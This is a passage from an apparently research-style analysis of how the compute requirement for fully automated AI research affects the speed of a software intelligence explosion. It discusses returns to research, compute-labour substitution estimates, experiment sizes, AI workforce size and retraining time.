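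There is little direct evidence on whether r falls in this way. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many kinds of algorithm over several decades, which found that for very large problems, nearly half hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Rapid progress in one kind of algorithm evidently doesn't guarantee progress in another.

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why an acceleration might be short-lived. First, some improvements have limited room. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can only double. Second, AI may improve one part of a process but not another. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of compute and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute, total efficiency only about doubles.

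Over several decades, developers might switch to a fundamentally different kind of AI. That could open up new ideas and raise r, but the new approach could also be harder to improve. Either way, estimates of r from today's language models would be a poor guide.

If full automation comes late because software research became less productive, the delay is evidence of a low r, but not if the only cause was a high compute requirement. In the second case, research done during the delay may still have used up many of the easier ideas.

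### What r would mean for decoupling

If r, corrected for fixed compute, is above 1 when AI takes over research, a high compute requirement could delay takeoff without making it slow. This would support weak decoupling, but it would support strong decoupling only if the extra years of research didn't change r or the initial speed-up.

If the corrected r is below 1, long-run software progress depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. Suppose experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers grow at the same rate, and the elasticity of substitution is 1. The growth equation then settles at

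growth rate of A = growth rate of compute × r / (1 − r × labour share)

where r is the value before correction. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's inputs (r = 0.96 and a labour share of one-third), software grows about 1.4 times as fast as compute, measured in continuous growth rates. If the supply of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, software improves about fivefold a year and effective compute rises by four orders of magnitude in just over three years. If full automation comes after the investment boom, when compute grows only 1.6-fold a year, the same increase takes about eight years.

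These figures describe the pace after any initial speed-up has faded, which could take years.

The link to hardware also weakens gradually as the corrected r approaches 1. If r is 1.8 before correction and labour's share is one-half, the corrected value is 0.9 and software eventually grows 18 times as fast as compute. Slow growth in the chip supply could then support very fast software progress.

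## Whether AI experiments must grow with the largest models

The corrections for fixed compute assume that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is 1. If it is below 1, adding labour while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a limit, and if it is above 1, the corrections overstate how much scarce chips slow the software loop. The first estimates from AI companies fall on both sides of 1, depending on whether researchers must test their ideas on models close in size to the largest ones.

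### Estimates from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, inferred the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on how well one can replace the other:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

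K is experiment compute, L is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using about 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took most of DeepMind's wages and a few years of OpenAI's from financial statements, and the rest from job adverts and salary websites. They used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using as the price of compute.

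They had no figures for experiment compute over time, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, which was the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

With compute itself as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and a software loop would accelerate whenever λ exceeds β, regardless of labour's share.

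Whitfill and Wu then replaced experiment compute with the number of full-size experiments it could support. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If σ is zero, the loop would accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

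A second set of standard errors, from simulations, is larger (0.66 and 0.42), but each estimate is still more than two standard errors from 1, one above and one below.

### Why one modelling choice reverses the answer

Suppose wages stay the same for several years while the price of a FLOP falls tenfold and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold. A company responds by using 1,000 times as much experiment compute per employee.

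If compute is the input, a tenfold price cut has led to a thousandfold increase in use, so σ is 3. If full-size tests are the input, each test now takes 1,000 times as many operations, each at a tenth of the old price, so a test costs 100 times as much. The company still runs as many tests per employee as before and has not replaced any with labour, so σ is 0.

The real data follow roughly this pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-size test became more expensive.

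Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the equation shouldn't change σ, but it changes it completely. This argument is suggestive at best, because adding a variable can also make a flawed equation worse.

The second version also has the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of full-size tests never varies in their data. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and largely cancels out. The resulting estimate of σ reflects only how headcount moved with prices and provides very little evidence of how companies substituted between researchers and tests. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that fixing experiment compute this way could make the estimate badly wrong.

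Later figures show that the one-third ratio was rough. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. All three companies therefore spent at least three times as much on other work as on final runs. That other work included experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The one-third ratio came from OpenAI's own division between "training" and "research", and Epoch AI notes that it is unknown how OpenAI draws that line.

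If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would only shift the constant and leave σ unchanged. A ratio that rose or fell over the decade would distort both estimates, and three snapshots are too few to tell whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with full-size tests as the input |
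|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the second column of estimates, but the first is less stable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to slightly below 1, and the data from 2020 onwards are compatible with a value of 1.

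Both versions also treat the companies' choices as responses to prices. But these companies bought more compute largely because investors gave them more money and larger models worked better. Attributing the whole increase to cheaper chips will overstate how well compute substitutes for labour.

### Where the compute requirement comes back in

The choice between the two versions determines whether a high compute requirement helps the software loop. In Whitfill and Wu's second version,

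number of useful tests = x × experiment compute / compute in the largest training run

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller models. If a test must be full size, x is 1. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth as large, x is 1,000.

With x at 1, a company whose experiment compute is ten times that of its largest training run can run ten tests. This is true whether the largest run takes 10^31 or 10^36 FLOP, because each test also takes 100,000 times as much compute in the second case. If raw compute were the scarce input, a company with the larger run would have 100,000 times as much of it when AI took over research, and its ceiling would be 100,000 times higher.

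A high compute requirement could even reduce the number of experiments developers run, because they can meet it partly by shifting chips from experiments to the largest training run.

Once the loop is running on a fixed stock of chips, better software doesn't change the ratio either, because it makes experiments and the largest run more efficient by the same proportion. A company that keeps using all the efficiency gains to train more capable models will be able to run as many full-size tests at the end as at the start.

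### Whether experiments can stay small

In the 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson anticipated this argument and answered that a company does not have to make its test models more capable whenever its software improves. If it holds their capability constant, doubling software efficiency lets it run twice as many experiments. The software loop would then increase both inputs to research.

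Suppose better software multiplies experiment compute and research labour equally. In the standard formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears and progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. Ho and Whitfill's original estimates of the returns, which imply acceleration, would then apply without the correction for fixed compute.

*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related point that the elasticity describes how labour and compute combine at one moment. The loop depends on whether accumulated ideas will make the same chips more productive later, which the elasticity does not settle.

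The reply holds only if the compute needed for experiments, which consist largely of training, falls about as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers. It also requires that lessons from models of a fixed capability still apply to much more capable ones.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on how large experiments have needed to be. It lists 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. For about half of the innovations, the experiments used no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments for the original transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute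 used in the largest training run in 2022.

But the compute used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost none. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At those rates, experiment compute grows about fourfold for every tenfold increase in training compute.

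That is between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model. If the pattern continued and experiment compute kept pace with the largest run, a developer whose largest run was 100,000 times bigger could run about 80 times as many tests. A high compute requirement would then bring more tests, but the number of tests would grow far less than the compute.

The growth rate could overstate or understate how quickly experiments' compute needs grow. Researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it, and Barnett expects that they would run smaller experiments and stop failing ones earlier if chips were scarce. But the figures leave out unsuccessful experiments, secret innovations at leading companies, and everything done after initial training. They also often leave out the later work needed to check that an idea still helps in a large model.

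Davidson also argues that if software progress required near-full-size experiments, it should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet software progress apparently didn't slow.

This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker than it looks. Leading developers came to control a larger share of the world's chips, so the number of tests each could run may have fallen much less than the world total. Some of the measured software progress also came from using the transformer in ever-larger runs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about how much of the progress came from this, the discovery of new ideas may have slowed without the slowdown appearing in the historical estimates.

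### Predicting large runs from small ones

A company could also run more tests by learning to extrapolate from smaller ones, which raises x in the formula. Each improvement in x increases the number of tests only once. To keep up with an AI workforce that keeps doubling, x would have to keep doubling too, and after ten doublings the company would be extrapolating from models about a thousandth as large as before.

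Small experiments are more likely to be useful if the compute requirement is high. Suppose full automation takes 10^33 FLOP after allowing for better software. An experiment with a millionth of that compute would still use 10^27 FLOP, over 300 times as much as the largest training run in 2022. If a test model only has to reach a certain absolute size to show interesting behaviour, a software feedback loop that starts late should have plenty of useful experiments to run.

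Extrapolation from small training runs to larger ones has a mixed record. In 2020, OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. The rule worked at the sizes OpenAI had tested but wasted compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error to the study's use of small models, its incomplete count of their parameters and its badly chosen training schedule. DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the mistake increased the compute needed by less than a factor of ten across much of the range developers have used.

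Their own experiments are more encouraging. They estimated from very small models that the transformer needed about 77 times less compute than the LSTM at the scale of 2017's training runs. Two earlier estimates, made by other methods, were 60 times and 20 to 50 times. Researchers therefore got roughly the right answer from small models when they compared the trend across several sizes instead of relying on one. But they did so years after everyone knew the transformer was worth studying, and automated researchers would have to pick out the next such design from thousands of candidates.

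Josephson concludes that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. The transformer only partly fits this description, because its inventors found it with little compute, but it took much larger runs to show how much it helped. If that is typical, a shortage of compute would hold back the testing of ideas more than their discovery.

### Better choices and cheaper routes

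Automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments by better predicting which ones will be useful. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, giving the AI a fixed compute budget for its experiments. The potential gain depends on how many experiments are now wasted. If one in ten yields a useful result, perfect foresight could make progress about ten times faster with the same chips. Any further speedup would require better ideas, so that each successful experiment achieved more.

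Davidson thinks better researchers would help a lot. The note cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Estimates of σ from other industries reflect changes in the number of workers, so they don't measure the effect of smarter or faster ones. But eight guesses about the best people now alive are weak evidence of what much better researchers could do with the same chips.

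Companies that follow the leaders offer a test of whether good information can replace experiments. They can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and rivals' models, much as an excellent researcher might judge in advance which ideas will work. If this information replaces experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu found a larger share at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, whose share was close to OpenAI's. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that calculation removes only those models' training runs and not the research behind them. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

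Some kinds of research need few experiments of any size. Davidson mentions better scaffolding and using AI to generate training data for its successors, and argues that only one route to much more capable AI has to work. Automated researchers could then concentrate on the route with the highest elasticity, so the bottleneck would depend on that route.

Developing nine of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list took a negligible number of operations. Many were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't need to train a model to know that the result wouldn't change. Some still needed a great deal of hardware for short periods. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, on hardware with about 600 times the capacity of that used for the transformer. Faster ways to do the same calculation also run out sooner than other improvements,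 because there is a limit to how efficient a calculation can become.

Davidson expects companies to reorganise research around whatever is plentiful. In most industries, labour and capital replace each other more easily over decades than within a year, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working. AI researchers who think quickly might invent them in days or weeks. This is plausible for work done entirely in software, but reorganising research does not shorten an experiment that takes a month to run.

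### Whether companies are short of researchers or chips

A critic objected in the discussion of Davidson's note that the ceiling depends on an unstated assumption about the present. A hypothetical company could have all of today's AI chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. With ρ at −0.5 and equal weights, the formula implies that adding a billion superintelligent colleagues would make this company's progress only four times as fast. That is absurd, because real companies with ordinary staff already progress much faster than that. The mistake is giving labour and compute equal weights when the company is very short of labour.

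The weight on compute, α, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when a company has 1% more compute than today. The ceiling on progress is α^(1/ρ) times today's pace, so the same elasticity, σ, can produce very different ceilings depending on α. The table uses a σ of about 0.7, the manufacturing value that Epoch AI used.

| What companies are short of today | Weight on compute | Ceiling on the pace of progress |
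|---|---|---|
| Mainly researchers | 0.2 | 56 times today's |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 6 times |
| Mainly compute | 0.8 | 1.7 times |

Davidson replied that neither input is so scarce that the other is useless, because companies pay very high salaries for good researchers and those researchers ask for more compute. This supports an intermediate weight but leaves a wide range. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the weight equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling to less than three times today's pace.

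The critic also noted that companies had spent a rising share of their budgets on chips, even though compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and the number of researchers by only three or four. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, labour should have become so scarce that additional chips were almost worthless, and the share spent on chips should have fallen. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute.

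The argument is weaker if the input is the number of full-size tests, which has changed much less. Davidson guessed that effective research labour had grown only about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less experienced recruits. If labour and tests started with equal weights and the number of tests stayed constant, a tenfold increase in labour at a σ of 0.7 would raise the weight on tests to about 0.7. Tests would be scarcer relative to labour, but extra researchers would still be useful, which is roughly how the industry looks.

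Davidson thought another of the critic's examples was the strongest argument against this version. If OpenAI's staff all thought ten times more slowly, the company would probably make much slower progress with the same chips. It would be a strange coincidence if thinking speed mattered a lot up to today's human level but hardly at all beyond it.

### Experiments on the value of experiments

Company budgets and thought experiments are poor substitutes for varying the amount of compute and measuring the effect. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve software. They also propose testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs still help in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data. They concede that the most informative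 tests would need enough compute for a leading training run, which very few organisations have.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

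The survey would be cheap but could answer only part of the question. If σ is near zero and tests already limit progress, doubling the number of researchers would achieve almost nothing, and managers would probably notice. But doubling the number has almost the same effect whether σ is 0.67 or 1, and no manager's guess is precise enough to tell the two apart. The difference becomes large only with something like 100 times as many researchers. AI agents make an increase of that size possible, so experiments with them would be more informative as well as cheaper.

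Completed work has so far answered related questions. Gundlach and colleagues carried out part of the scaling test in November 2025. They found that later changes to the transformer and a switch between two common training methods each made about the same difference at every size they tried, so researchers could have judged these changes in small runs. Only the transformer itself made a difference that varied with size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated software progress from models' test results, had too few models of widely different sizes to examine the effect of scale.

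The researchers who proposed random compute budgets had not reported results from such a trial by September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they wanted. In October, Tadepalli left the different uses of compute in AI research to future work. *TasteVal* already has much of what such a trial needs. An AI researcher chooses the experiments and a separate coding agent runs them, with a budget of 40 hours on a single H100. Repeating its tasks with 4, 40 and 400 hours, and with different numbers of AI researchers, would measure how well thinking replaces compute in small experiments. Testing whether the result also holds for the largest models would still require a developer with enough chips to train one.

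## How the compute requirement changes the strength of the software loop

The compute requirement affects how many experiments and AI researchers a developer can run, how much software progress people have already made, how much is still possible, and perhaps how long each new system takes to train. Some of these effects strengthen the software loop and others weaken it.

### The size of the AI workforce

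After training an AI system, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it. Davidson estimated that if full automation takes 10^36 FLOP of training and each copy takes 10^16 FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms, there will be enough compute for about 10 trillion copies. Davidson doesn't spell out the steps, but a training run of 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, gives the same answer:

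10^36 FLOP / 10^7 seconds = 10^29 FLOP per second

10^29 FLOP per second / 10^16 FLOP per second for each copy = 10^13 copies

With a requirement of 10^28 FLOP, the same arithmetic gives only 100,000 copies. Better software doesn't change either number of copies if it reduces the compute needed for training and for running the AI by the same factor.

Davidson warned that with a requirement below 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few AI workers to speed up research much. Tens of thousands of people already worked on software for leading AI systems in 2023, so 100,000 AI copies would outnumber them only a few times over, even if every copy did research. If a fifth of the copies did, there would be 20,000 AI researchers. A very low requirement would therefore bring full automation early but make the software loop start weakly, which reverses the usual link between the requirement and takeoff speed.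 The weak start might still slow takeoff only slightly, because AI researchers don't sleep and may think much faster than people. Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of full automation even in this case.

A requirement that low now looks unlikely. If effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year since 2022, the rate that fitted the data in early 2025, the largest training runs reached roughly 6 × 10^28 by 2026 without producing full automation. Developers also have more chips. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on the compute that one leading developer has today, and they assume that expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as current systems.

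The gap between 100,000 and 10 trillion workers is also too wide if AI that takes more compute to train also takes more compute to run. Under DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the compute needed to run each copy rises with the square root of training compute, and so does the size of the workforce. Applied to Davidson's 10 trillion copies at 10^36 FLOP, the rule gives a billion copies at 10^28 FLOP. This is an inference from the two sources, and it holds only if the training requirement is high because the model must be large. If AI instead needs longer training, each copy may take no more compute to run.

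Davidson and Houlden make a similar calculation for a single company. They assume that it trains its first fully automated AI researcher with 10^28 actual FLOP, that its chips perform 10^21 FLOP per second, and that each AI worker needs as much compute as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 FLOP per second. The company can then run a million AI workers. If it employs 1,000 human researchers, that is enough to replace each of them with about 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. If software had by then become 1,000 times more efficient than in 2020, the 10^28 FLOP would correspond to a requirement of 10^31 FLOP with 2020 software. So a requirement well below Davidson's median could still increase a company's research labour about 1,000-fold.

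A high training requirement doesn't guarantee a large AI research workforce. Tadepalli points out that the supply of AI research labour depends on the compute used to run trained systems, not the compute used to train them. The requirement matters because a developer that has met it probably owns many chips, but those chips can't run AI researchers if the developer immediately uses them to train its next model.

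Developers might also use part of the surplus before they reach the requirement. In one of Davidson's examples, a developer stops at a training run of 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of what full automation needs, and compensates by giving the weaker system far more compute to run on. With enough compute to run 100 billion fully capable workers, the developer might get the output of a billion. Full automation would then arrive sooner, but with the output of a billion workers rather than 10 trillion.

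In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Raising the training requirement for full automation from 10^31 to 10^36 FLOP would then make the initial pace 32 times faster if the compute needed to run each AI researcher stayed the same, or 5.6 times faster if it rose with the square root of training compute. Nobody has observed this relationship over such a range, and the gain could be close to zero if a shortage of experiments limits research.

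### Software progress made before automation

A higher compute requirement takes longer to reach, and people keep improving software in the meantime. When AI takes over the research, the same chips can therefore run more AI researchers, but the easiest improvements have already been made. All else equal, the extra progress makes the software loop start faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

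The effect is fairly small when r is near 1. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, r is 1.2, and starting with software that is 1,000 times better makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, so that r is 0.8, progress starts 40% slower.

This comparison assumes that an AI researcher costs the same to run, with given software, whether the requirement is high or low. If a higher requirement makes each researcher more expensive, better software may not raise their number enough to make up for the harder ideas. The starting pace is proportional to

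(number of AI researchers)^0.3 / (software efficiency)^0.25

The table applies this formula to a requirement 100,000 times higher and shows how many times faster software progress would be at the start than with the lower requirement. The results are inferences from Davidson and Houlden's median values and leave out any benefit from more compute for experiments.

| How developers meet the higher requirement | Each copy costs the same to run | Running cost rises with the square root of training compute |
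|---|---|---|
| More chips only | 32 times | 5.6 times |
| More chips and better software, about 316-fold each | 7.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Better software only | 1.8 times | 0.3 times |

If developers rely only on better software and running costs rise, the software loop starts at about a third of the pace even though r is above 1, but it can still accelerate afterwards. The middle row is closest to recent trends, in which software efficiency and chip supply have each grown roughly threefold a year. At those rates, meeting the higher requirement would take about five more years, and the software loop would start between slightly and several times faster.

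### Room left before software reaches its limits

Software improvement has limits, and a loop that starts further from them can accelerate for longer. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude after AI takes over its own development.

They estimated how much AI software could improve by comparing AI with human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Before GPT-6 came out, they assumed that it would need 10^29 FLOP to train and that each of its operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. Human learning would then be 100,000 times more efficient, which suggests that AI software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They added another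 four to 12 for improvements on human learning, for a total of nine to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

Davidson and Houlden later broke down the possible improvements on human learning.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain-sized model | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
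| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different human minds | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination among copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest potential saving in training compute comes from the brain's shortage of data. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, counting one per second. DeepMind's rule recommends about 20 data points per model parameter. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller model trained on much more data could match human performance with over 10,000 times less training compute. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different rule.

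The gains in the table multiply to between four and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to ten because some of the gains may overlap. They assumed that the first AI to automate AI research would take about 10^28 FLOP to train, which makes it two to six orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Adding this gap to the gains brings their total to between six and 16 orders of magnitude.

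They describe much of this as guesswork. The gains would also be far larger than any researchers have measured. The best example they found was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. The comparison with human learning also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. If AI has to repeat some of what evolution did, the limits are closer than the comparison makes them look.

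A high compute requirement could mean more room for improvement. In the comparison with human learning, the room left is

orders of magnitude between the training run and 10^24 FLOP + room beyond human learning

Suppose software is 1,000 times more efficient than in 2020 when full automation arrives, and that it can eventually become seven orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. If full automation requires 10^31 FLOP with 2020 software, the training run takes 10^28 actual FLOP. That is four orders of magnitude more than human learning takes, so software can still improve by 4 + 7 = 11 orders of magnitude. If the requirement is 10^36, the run takes 10^33 FLOP and leaves 9 + 7 = 16. No source varies the requirement in this way, but the result follows from using human learning as the benchmark, because the more compute AI needs to match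 people, the less efficient its software must be.

The extra room for software improvement disappears if developers meet the higher requirement entirely with better software instead of more chips. That would use five orders of magnitude of improvement and leave 11. This weakens the argument that a late arrival lowers r by using up the available improvements, because if arrival is late due to a high requirement, more improvements were available to begin with.

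More room for software to improve lets progress accelerate for longer, because r falls to zero as software reaches its limits in Davidson and Houlden's model. If r starts at 1.2 and the limits are six orders of magnitude away, progress stops accelerating after software improves tenfold. If they are 16 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates until software has improved about 460-fold.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that higher limits allow a higher top speed, because progress has longer to accelerate. They think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so eventually, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

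Room for improvement is useful only if AI can find the improvements. A high compute requirement might mean that efficient learning methods are unusually hard to discover, in which case r could be low even though the limits are far away.

Some improvements may also need training runs that keep growing. Davidson and Houlden suspect that researchers have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale of hardware, and a software loop on a fixed stock of chips cannot do that. The efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every nine months by a general measure but every 16 months at a fixed level of capability, so they reduced their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for this effect.

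Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed depend on scale. A developer with a high compute requirement may therefore have just reached a scale where many easy ideas remain, but it will need more chips to reach new scales.

Inefficient learning can give the software loop more to improve, but it can also slow the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that the first AI to match people at AI research will think faster and know more than they do, but will need much more data to learn something new. It will have learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs written by people. No such material will exist for the techniques it invents, so it may be worse at using them than at using older techniques. It could write its own training material, but this takes compute, and AI often learns less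 well from such material than from human writing.

Forethought expects the problem to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Even if every new technique takes 50% longer to master, each step can still take less time than the one before. This prediction is less reliable if full automation arrives late, because a fundamentally different kind of AI might have other weaknesses.

### How long one pass around the loop takes

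The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer must find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the system can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth could become infinite in a finite time.

Under Ord's theorem, AI's abilities can grow without limit in a finite time only if the gains from successive passes around the loop add up to infinity and the times the passes take add up to a finite total. If the first pass takes six months and each later pass takes half as long as the one before, all the passes fit within a year. If each pass also adds the same amount to AI's abilities, however small, those abilities grow beyond any limit by the end of that year.

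If every pass through the software loop takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains cannot reach infinity. The same limit can hold even if the passes keep getting shorter. If the second pass takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time still grows without limit. Only finitely many passes then fit into any finite period, so making each gain larger doesn't help.

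Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developers can redesign a model's scaffolding, the programs around it, in seconds, but new methods for its initial training take months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system. A model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding will probably run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves.

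Once the model includes a minimum generation time, an r above 1 doesn't imply infinite growth, though growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord considers it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential when the loop could get no shorter, and then level off as AI approached its limits.

Takeoff could still be fast. If each pass makes software ten times better and takes 100 days, software improves a millionfold in about 20 months, or in six months if each pass takes 30 days.

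Training new systems from scratch is the most obvious limit on generation time, since leading training runs take about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this would stop progress from accelerating. It assumes that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, developers must also halve the length of each training run to keep up. One more doubling of efficiency lets them do this by training an equally capable model with half the compute, so doubling the pace takes six software doublings instead of five. If it took only one doubling without retraining, it would take two with retraining, so retraining makes the biggest difference in the most explosive cases.

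This calculation assumes that developers have shortened their training runs gradually as progress sped up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which the first training run is still long when software progress is already about ten times faster than today. The developer then divides its training compute equally between research and continual retraining. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in the model's equations.

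| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With a first run of 100 days, retraining makes the process take more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that the process is unlikely to finish within ten months unless developers shorten their training runs beforehand or find large improvements that don't require retraining. Only the extreme case in the bottom row finishes sooner. The model can reach infinity only because it updates the AI continuously, with no minimum generation time, so Ord's theorem suggests that these figures are a guide only to the early part of the process.

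Developers can keep making progress without waiting for retraining. They can improve software while the next model trains, make existing models run on less compute, or improve one model repeatedly through fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected improvements of this last kind are equivalent to five to 30 times more effective compute, and note that developers could test some of them within a day. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much such methods can improve a model.

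None of these studies addresses whether a higher compute requirement would make each pass through the software loop take longer. It wouldn't have to, because a developer with 100,000 times as much training to do can finish in the same time if it has 100,000 times as much effective compute per second. The workforce calculation assumes this by using 10^7 seconds for both requirements. But two inferences suggest that passes could take longer under the high requirement.

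If full automation requires relatively little compute, the largest training run may still use a small share of the world's chips when AI takes over research. A developer that then obtained ten times as many chips could cut a 100-day run to ten days, provided it could divide the work among them. If the requirement is high, the largest run may already use too large a share of the world's chips for developers to speed it up this way.

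The compute requirement could instead be high because AI must learn from tasks that take weeks to give feedback. More chips would let AI attempt more of these tasks at once, but wouldn't make each task finish sooner. If later systems had to learn in the same way, each pass through the software loop would take weeks or more, however good the software became.

### A low and a high requirement compared

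The table compares requirements of 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP. For the higher requirement, it shows two extreme cases, in which developers make up the difference entirely with more chips or entirely with better software. Recent trends suggest something in between. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences not found in any source. The starting pace and the room left use Davidson and Houlden's median values.

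| | Requirement of 10^31 FLOP | 10^36 FLOP, met with more chips | 10^36 FLOP, met with better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency compared with 2020 (assumed) | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 million times |
| AI workers that the training chips can run | 100 million to 30 billion* | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Starting pace of software progress, compared with the low requirement | 1 | 5.6 to 32 times* | 0.3 to 1.8 times* |
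| Room left for better software | 11 orders of magnitude* | 16 orders of magnitude* | 11 orders of magnitude* |
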